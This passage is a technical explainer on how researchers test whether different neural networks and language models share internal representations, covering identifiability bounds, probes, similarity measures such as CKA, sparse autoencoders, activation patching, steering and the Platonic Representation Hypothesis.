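Whether close outputs imply similar vectors therefore depends on what "close" means. Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, which gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. They first choose a reference token y₀ and calculate how much a token's log-probability, relative to that of y₀, varies from context to context:

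ψ_p(y) = standard deviation over x of [log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x)]

Dividing by ψ puts the two models on a common scale. The main part of the distance is then the largest value, over tokens y, of

standard deviation over x of [log p(y | x) / ψ_p(y) − log q(y | x) / ψ_q(y)]

A second part makes the same comparison with contexts and tokens swapped, and two further terms with a very small weight compare the ψ values themselves. The distance is the largest of these parts. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' vectors is at most 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 0 means that the vectors are the same up to the permitted transformations.

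In the simulation with lengthening unembeddings, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished, correctly showing that the models had not become more alike. But the guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only when 2Mε is below 1. For a width of 2, the distance must be under 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair scored 1.55. For a width of 768, it must be under about 0.00065.

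The distance between two networks' outputs and the dissimilarity of their representation vectors seem to move together, even where the guarantee is too weak to require it. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 small networks at each of five hidden-layer widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane. Both measures were lower on average and varied less among wider networks. They suggest that something about larger networks may favour similar representations. Alternatively, the narrow networks may have learned the task less well. In the six-class version, the researchers excluded four of the 20 narrowest networks because they failed to reach 90% accuracy.

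A simpler measure followed in a second paper. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the scores, or logits, directly. Let u(x) be the list of a model's scores after context x, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance is the average over contexts of

‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

In the example with "thief" and "sandwich", the logit distance is about 3.1 both before and after the two words become a hundred times rarer. A small logit distance does guarantee a high mean canonical correlation:

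mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where d is the logit distance and μ measures how much the scores vary in the weakest of the M directions available to them. If one of those directions hardly affects the scores, μ is tiny and the models may differ along it without much effect on d.

The 2026 paper also shows that if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some floor τ, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor cannot be higher than 1/50,000, and at that value the multiplier is about 23 million. Real floors are much lower, so a KL divergence that looks negligible still permits large differences.

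Developers often train a small "student" model to reproduce a larger teacher's probabilities, usually by minimising the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared such students with others that minimised the difference in logits. On a synthetic task, both kinds matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On pictures of birds, the KL students classified the birds accurately, but linear probes on their embeddings identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly better than chance. The teacher's embeddings encoded these attributes well, and probes on the best logit students came within 17 percentage points of the teacher.

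On both of these tasks, the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so poor optimisation may partly explain the KL students' worse results. Even so, the bird classifiers show that a model can learn another's answers without learning the concepts that a probe could find in the original. All these students were small classifiers, so it remains unclear whether language models distilled in this way lose similar information.

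### Conditions that real comparisons break

The identifiability theorem is also hard to apply to two chatbots because it takes full probability distributions as given, while the studies in the previous section mostly had sampled text. With 50 answers per model, the number Jiang and colleagues drew for each prompt, each of the first two models in the "thief" and "sandwich" example has a 61% chance of producing only rivers. Estimating the probability of a token that appears once in 100,000 answers would take several hundred thousand samples for that one prompt, and the theorem requires the probabilities after every context.

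The theorem also requires the two models to have the same width and the same list of tokens. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the diversity condition and with it the requirement of equal width, so a wide model can be compared with a narrow one. When the embeddings or unembeddings don't span the whole space, equal probabilities still imply an invertible linear map, but only between certain subspaces of the two models, and whatever lies outside those subspaces remains undetermined. The result doesn't help when two models split text into different tokens, as models from different companies commonly do.

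### Hidden layers can differ much more

Interpretability researchers mostly care about the layers before the last, where most of a model's computation happens. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the theorem to those layers as an open problem. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly which hidden representations are compatible with the same outputs in a much simpler kind of network.

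Their network has two linear layers. The first matrix turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. This is the same freedom as in the theorem about final layers.

A wide hidden layer can also carry information about the input that is irrelevant to the task, in directions that W₂ ignores or cancels. If one network carries a lot of this information and another carries none, no linear transformation can recover the first network's hidden vectors from the second's. The diversity condition rules this out for a language model's final vector, because the tens of thousands of unembeddings together use every direction of that vector. Nothing guarantees that the same is true of a hidden layer.

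Braun and colleagues trained a network to link items to their places in a hierarchy of categories. They then found weights for which the items' hidden vectors, when plotted, formed the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task as well as any network could. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they altered the hidden activations for 1,024 images until together they looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set, though the network's exact outputs could change. With a stricter method that preserves the outputs exactly, for instance by adding hidden neurons with no outgoing connections, they could still make the similarities between the images' hidden activations stop reflecting the task.

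Two networks can also have the same hidden vectors but compute different functions, because their second layers can use those vectors differently. When Braun and colleagues tested how well one network's hidden vectors predicted another's, the result depended more on whether the networks carried irrelevant information than on whether they computed the same function.

Nobody finds elephants in networks that have been left as training made them. The digit network began with an orderly representation in which images of the same digit resembled one another, and the researchers had to disrupt it on purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore asked what might favour orderly solutions. Good performance on new data does not, since networks with arbitrary hidden vectors can generalise just as well. Nor does resistance to noise in the input. But if small random errors affect the weights themselves, the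 expected loss of an optimal linear network rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs. This quantity is the total size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights. Any irrelevant information in the hidden layer makes the first term larger, so the networks that tolerate such errors best carry none. Their hidden vectors are fixed up to rotation and reflection, which means that all distances and angles between them are determined by the task.

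Many common training methods favour small weights, either by design or as a side effect, and could push networks towards such solutions. If so, two networks trained on the same task might well have similar hidden layers. But the similarity would come from how they were trained, and matching outputs alone would not guarantee it. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, and the experiments with digits used a small nonlinear one. It is unknown how strongly the same pressure acts on the many layers of a transformer. Networks can also solve the same task with very different algorithms, as a later section discusses.

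### What the scores reveal about the inside

A model's outputs do reveal some definite information about its internals, most clearly its width. Every score is computed from the same final vector of M numbers, where M is the width, so the list of scores can vary in only M independent directions, however many tokens the vocabulary has. Suppose we record the smallest GPT-2's full list of scores after each of 2,000 contexts, giving a table with 2,000 rows and about 50,000 columns. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, will be at most 768, the model's width. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) cites work that used this limit to extract information about models available only through an online interface.

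Golowich and colleagues then asked whether something similar holds for longer stretches of text. They built a larger table, in which each row is an opening text and each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the token's score after the opening and continuation. The softmax bottleneck limits the columns for any one continuation to rank M, but each new continuation could add another M, so the bottleneck doesn't imply that the whole table has low rank.

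The tables were nevertheless close to low rank. A table's singular values give the strength of each of its independent directions, and the i-th largest was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most models and 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model. When α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough to approximate a table to a given relative accuracy however large the table grows, but when α is below ½, the required rank grows with the table. The smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.37 before training, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

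Values like 0.536 are not far above the threshold, and the largest tables covered about 10,000 openings. Extending the pattern to all possible text is an extrapolation, though the exponent stayed nearly constant as the tables grew.

A low rank means that the model's predictions after one opening are approximately a weighted sum of its predictions after others. Golowich and colleagues found that these relationships partly carried over from one model to another and largely held when the continuations were random strings of tokens. In one experiment, they generated plausible continuations of a Wikipedia passage by combining the model's scores after unrelated nonsense openings. To find the weights, they still had to query the model on the passage followed by nonsense.

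Shared linear relationships tell us more about the models' representations than a shared metaphor does, because the identifiability theorem lets us infer linear relationships in the final layer from those in the outputs. If a model's scores after one context are a fixed linear combination of its scores after other contexts, then under the diversity condition the embeddings of those contexts have the same relationship. But the models shared only some of these relationships, and models trained on similar text could learn similar relationships from it.

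The rank also leaves open how a model does its work. Golowich and colleagues proved that any model whose tables have rank at most d produces exactly the same probabilities as a much simpler device, a time-varying input-switched affine network. It keeps a state s of d numbers, and after each token z it updates the state with a matrix chosen according to that token and its position t:

s_t = A_(z,t) s_(t−1)

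A second matrix turns the state into scores for the next token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) starts from this equivalence to reconstruct a model from its scores. The equivalence is approximate for a transformer because its score tables are only approximately low rank. The simpler model, a chain of matrix multiplications, has no attention or MLPs and never revisits earlier tokens. We can therefore use the scores to estimate how many numbers a summary of the text needs for predicting what comes next, but a transformer and the simpler model could both fit that estimate.

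## How do researchers test for a shared representation?

Researchers use different methods to test the four claims from the first section, which range from shared information to a shared causal role. They all require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public.

### Probes

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes sentences that treat time as moving from sentences that treat it as standing still. We label a few thousand sentences of each kind, run the model on them and record its activation vector h at a chosen layer. A linear probe turns each vector into a probability:

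P(moving | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. We then test the probe on sentences we held back from training. These should use different vocabulary, because otherwise we could mistake a probe that detects "river" and "flow" for one that detects ideas about time.

Even on held-out examples, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can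 succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorising random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

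A weakness of the control is that its score also depends on the representation, since a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, after a probe that looked selective in the paper's other tests scored 74.5% on random tags.

A control task also has to let a probe use the same shortcut that the real task allows. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by estimating an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels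 shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in their main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

If separate probes succeed on two models, both carry the information, but transferring one probe between them is a harder test. The second model has its own coordinates, so we first fit a linear map between the two models' activations on unrelated text. We then convert the probe with this map and try it on the second model without further training. Success suggests that the concept has the same position in both models relative to everything that the map aligns. As a control, we can fit a second map to mismatched pairs of texts. A probe converted with that map should fail.

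Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and differences between activations transform differently when converted from one model to another. If the map multiplies activations by a matrix A, it also multiplies differences between them by A, but probe weights must be multiplied by the inverse of Aᵀ. With the matrix diag(2, ½) from the previous section, the difference (3, 1) becomes (6, 0.5), while a probe with weights (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 2). A list of numbers that looks like "the direction for moving time" in one model can therefore correspond to two directions in the other, one for detecting the concept and one for adding it.

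A probe can read information that the model does not use, even if the probe is selective and transfers. For example, a hidden vector might contain two numbers, the first recording whether the text mentions water and the second whether it treats time as moving. If the next layer computes 5 × first + 0 × second, a probe can read the second number perfectly, but changing that number never affects the output. Training may leave such information in place because it does no harm. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

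### Similarity measures

To compare the geometry of two models, we run both on the same inputs and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. We then subtract each column's average from its entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is still among the most widely used measures, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). The linear version is

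CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. We can get the same number by listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in the first model, doing the same for the second, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the lists match up to an overall scale.

CKA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale, but not the stretching of one direction relative to another. Two models with identical outputs can therefore score well below 1, because their final vectors may differ by such a stretch. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this because a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives all representations the same score when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and no input's vector is a linear combination of the others. They also found that networks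 trained from different random starts develop similar large directions, a similarity that such a measure would ignore.

Angles and distances between vectors aren't meaningful everywhere in a transformer. An attention block decides which earlier tokens to use by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that we can stretch the queries and shrink the keys to match without changing what the model computes, so a CKA score for query vectors partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This change doesn't affect the residual stream.

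Nearest-neighbour overlap measures more local structure. For each input, we find the k closest other inputs in each model, calculate the share that the two models have in common, and average over all inputs. The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose each model places six words on a line, in three close pairs, and the second model swaps the first two pairs:

| | dog | wolf | river | stream | clock | watch |
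|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −5.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Second model | −0.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1.0. With a single column per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows of positions:

CKA = (Σxy)² / (Σx² Σy²) = 51.5² / (101.5 × 101.5) ≈ 0.26

The score is low because CKA also depends on the distances between pairs, and "dog" is now closer to "clock" than "river" is. The overlap depends on k as well, and with two neighbours per word it falls to 0.5, barely above the 0.4 expected from random neighbours.

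CKA can also be high when the neighbours don't match. For example, suppose one model's representations form two groups of 100 points centred at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a second model shuffles the points within each group, CKA stays at about 0.98, but the nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) drops to about 1%. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a formula for a compromise that applies CKA only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

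Neither score means much without a null baseline. Shuffling the rows of Y can provide this baseline by pairing each input in one model with a different input in the other. Scores can also rise with a model's width and depth, as the next section explains. Researchers can also test whether a measure finds corresponding layers in networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten copies each of two kinds of image classifier. CKA rated the corresponding layer as the most similar in 96% of cases for a convolutional network, but in only 35% for a small transformer. This may be because neighbouring layers of a transformer are much alike, since each one only adds to the residual stream. Whatever the reason, a high score between two transformers' layers doesn't show that those layers have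 the same function.

### Sparse autoencoders

Similarity scores don't tell us which feature in one model corresponds to which in another. To look for counterparts, researchers can use the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the first section. An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

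ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the few features that are active, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

where the penalty discourages the SAE from using many features at once. TopK SAEs enforce this directly by keeping only the k largest entries of z. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, rewrote the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation using at most 64 features from a dictionary of 16,384.

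An SAE's dictionary of features depends on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any other run.

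Many of these unshared features had clear interpretations, so an interpretable feature may still be missing from another run. Older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, and larger dictionaries were less consistent than smaller ones.

One reason for the instability is that several sets of directions can describe the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has

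(−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓)

The features within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7, no features count as shared.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule and a smaller dictionary. The unstable features, those that almost never reappeared, still occupied similar subspaces in different runs. They also mattered less than the stable features, since masking them did little damage to the reconstruction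 or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers masked four times as many. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features more often mentioned surface details such as fragments of words.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then scored how similarly the paired features were arranged in the two models and compared this with the score for random pairs. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, or whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, so the scores apply to the best-matched features rather than to all features.

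Any such comparison needs a second SAE run on the same model as a baseline. If two runs on one model share only 30% of their features, finding 30% in common between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Researchers also need a control for features that an SAE would find even in an untrained model, because, as Gerasimov and colleagues note, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also produce features with plausible interpretations.

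### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output. In ablation, they remove something. If u is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activation h with

h − (h · u)u

and let the rest of the model run. They can also set a whole component's output to zero, but a model never encounters this in normal use, and the documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, warns that the results need cautious reading for that reason.

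If "river" disappears after we remove a direction, the cause might be general damage. To check, we would need to remove random directions too and test whether the model can still do unrelated tasks. If "river" survives, the model may have a backup. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists tested for a backup in mice. When they briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves together, its activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. It took both experiments to show that each half could restore the other. We can test for backups in a language model in the same way, by removing the suspected ones both separately and together.

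The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), researchers removed a direction associated with Chinese from a Qwen model. The output was still 89% Chinese when they removed it at early and middle layers, but about 18% Chinese when they removed it at the final layer. Later layers may have restored the signal after the early removals, or the direction may only have begun to affect the output near the final layer.

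Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and record D, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one, and let the model continue from there.

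The effect is usually expressed as

(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the patch fully restores the preference for "Paris". As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, this direction tests whether the patched activation is sufficient for the answer. Patching from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run tests whether the activation is necessary. The results can differ. If two components each carry enough information for "Paris", patching either one restores it, but corrupting either one alone does nothing. If the model needs both, the pattern is reversed.

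Scores are a better basis for D than probabilities, which exaggerate changes near the point where the answer flips. With only two possible answers, raising D by 3 increases the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 5% if D starts at −6, but from 18% to 82% if it starts at −1.5. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that both the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt could change the conclusions. It recommends swapping in another token, as in the example, and suggests that some alternatives may have made the models behave abnormally.

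We should also try other donors, the prompts that supply the saved activation. A prompt about the Brandenburg Gate should push the answer towards "Berlin", and a sentence about cooking should not favour any city. If the cooking sentence raises D as much as the Eiffel Tower prompt does, the patch has only disrupted "Rome".

Patching a single direction can even produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but the model would answer "Paris" if it were 1. Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the Paris activation (1, 0) into the Rome activation (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The model then answers "Paris", so the diagonal appears to represent the city, although the model normally uses neither number. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*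 (2026) credits Makelov and colleagues with showing that patches can work through such dormant pathways, and notes that Wu and colleagues disputed how common these pathways are in practice.

Interventions commonly produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods, including SAEs and patching along an average difference. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other, even when the model behaved as predicted.

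Steering changes a model's activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often calculate v as the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. If adding v makes the property more common and subtracting it makes it less common, the evidence is stronger than if only one of these happens. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a vector for analogies raised the rating of a Gemma model's analogies from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the rating from 3.22 to 2.41.

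Researchers compare the results with steering by a random vector of the same length, to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In the Qwen study, steering from English towards Chinese at one layer made 99.4% of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. The difference was much smaller in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), where steering with language vectors gave a score of 65.9 on a set of multilingual maths problems and random vectors gave 62.4.

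Random vectors can also affect a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from story events in a category labelled "social". At one strength, a random vector reduced these events by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Relative to that random vector, the chosen direction still raised them by 23.7 points and its reverse lowered them by 17.8. Several random vectors would make a more reliable baseline than one.

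A specific effect does not establish what the vector represents. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept a task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unmodified models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. So at least part of the vector's effect was to promote a particular label, regardless of what it meant.

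When steering fails, there may be no single direction to find. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering worked best where the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. If the differences point in scattered directions, their average may represent none of them well.

### Stitching two models together

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers run the first model up to layer i, pass its activation through a linear map with a constant added, and feed the result into the second model after layer j. Only the map is trained. If the combined network performs almost as well as the second model alone, researchers often conclude that the two representations are functionally similar.

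Researchers often train the map by rewarding correct answers from the combined network. Balogh and Jelasity found that this can be misleading. When they stitched layers within one network, every layer should have been most similar to itself. Maps trained this way gave that result in only 64% of cases for the convolutional network and 24% for the transformer. The maps seem to produce abnormal activations that happen to make the second half answer correctly. When Balogh and Jelasity instead trained the map to reproduce the second model's own activations, every layer was most similar to itself.

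Successful stitching in one direction also isn't enough to show a shared representation. If the first model's layer contains everything the second needs and more, it will stitch well into the second, but the reverse may fail. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a good map in each direction. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites networks that could be stitched together even though they had learned to rely on different visual cues for the same task, and warns against calling them similar.

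### When several explanations fit

A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output.

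They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, which assigned different logical operations to their neurons. They then started from two algorithms, swapped activations between inputs, and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. This gave 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

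Among the other small networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer possible explanations, and a large language model, which performs many tasks, might have fewer still. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem.

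They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. It matters more for a claim about two models, because a researcher who finds the same algorithm in both may have picked one of many that fit each. The risk grows as the mapping from activations to algorithm becomes more flexible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the algorithm and the type of mapping on one model before looking at the second, then checking that the same procedure fails on networks with random weights.

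### From a shared answer to a causal claim

Suppose two models both say that time is a river, and we suspect that a shared representation of time as flowing causes this answer. Hu and colleagues list questions similar to the ones below but don't insist on a fixed order. A failure at any later step counts against the claim for the layer and method we used, but the representation could still exist in another form.

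1. Check that the models agree on the idea and not just the wording. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, asked groups of five copies of a model to discuss a false claim, then prompted them to find flaws in the consensus. The answers became more varied, but 94% of the Gemini responses he classified still supported the false claim, against 24% for GPT-4o mini. In our case, the regularity needs no special explanation if people choose the river as often as the models do, or if answers with different ideas get equally high similarity scores.

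2. Look for agreement that a stock phrase can't explain. If both models treat time as flowing, they should also agree on unfamiliar questions, such as what would happen to an invented creature that swims against time. If they agree only on well-known metaphors, a common source is the better explanation.

3. Train a probe for flowing time on each model and test it on new vocabulary. The claim fails if either probe does no better than its control, or if it works only on sentences that mention water.

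4. Transfer the probe from one model to the other with a map fitted to unrelated text. If it does no better than with a map fitted to mismatched texts, we have no evidence that the two models represent the concept in corresponding directions.

5. Remove the direction in each model, then add and subtract it. The claim that the models use it fails if random directions of the same length change the answer just as much, or if "river" is just as likely after we remove both the direction and its likely backups.

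6. Copy the activation between the models. An activation from a text in which time stands still should make the other model less likely to answer "river" and more likely to choose something motionless, but leave its answers about capital cities alone. We should write down in advance which later activations will change, and test both directions. The claim fails if an unrelated donor works equally well, or if the later activations change in different ways in the two models. We should also try a third model that rarely mentions rivers. If the transplant works just as well there, the shared representation may be real, but it doesn't explain why the first two models gave the same answer.

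## Do separately trained models develop similar representations?

Training may push models towards similar internal representations, although matching outputs don't guarantee this. If it does, two models could be likely to share a representation of time even before either has written about rivers. Comparing many models' activations directly can therefore help set the starting odds in the Bayesian calculation from the first section.

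### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a single way of representing the world, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and the hypothesis is that models recover more about those events as they grow and train on more data. They would eventually converge on a statistical model of reality, which represents how likely events in the world are to occur together.

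Two of the three reasons Huh and colleagues give for expecting convergence are the number of tasks and model capacity. The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. For example, a model that only has to tell dogs from cars can ignore the shape of a dog's ears, but one that must also identify breeds cannot. If there is a best representation, two large models are also more likely to reach it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations.

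Huh and colleagues' remaining reason is a bias towards simple solutions. A large model could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but they argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Braun and colleagues' result about small weights is a proven example of such a bias, though only for two-layer linear networks.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a suitable model, the dot product of two observations' vectors becomes, up to a constant,

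K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. For example, if a dog is present at 4% of moments, a leash at 1%, and both at 0.8%, then K is log 20, or about 3.0. If dogs and clouds occur together only as often as chance predicts, K is 0. Now suppose every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same dot products, and therefore the same distances.

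Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) add that it is unclear why K should matter for models trained on other objectives, including language models. K would also have to fit into vectors of a few thousand numbers while covering billions of observations, and they know of no evidence that it does. The prediction roughly holds in at least one case. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in images, and took other arrangements from language models trained on text. Both kinds roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

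### Matching pictures to captions

Huh and colleagues' main experiment tested whether language models and vision models agree about which things are similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and measured nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. The overlap rose steadily with the language model's skill at predicting text, and larger vision models also tended to match better. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of visual tasks were also more similar to each other than those that performed badly.

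The highest overlap between vision and language models in the main comparison was about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Random neighbours would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the agreement is above chance but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

They concede other limits too. Vision and language models may agree only on information that both images and text contain, because a sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In line with this, more detailed captions gave higher overlap. Specialised systems might not converge at all, because a model that only has to predict protein structures may do best with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. And some convergence might arise because researchers tend to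 prefer similar designs and aim for human-like behaviour.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

Researchers had also reported that CKA, the measure of overall geometry, rises with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher even if their representations are unrelated.

Part of the problem is that wide models can score high on CKA whatever they have learned. CKA compares the two models' lists of dot products between inputs, including each input's dot product with itself. In a very wide model, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each input's product with itself is far larger than its products with the others. This happens in both models, so their lists look alike. For n inputs represented by pure noise vectors of d numbers each, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs,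 this gives 0.11 at a width of 128 and 0.50 at a width of 1,024. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width.

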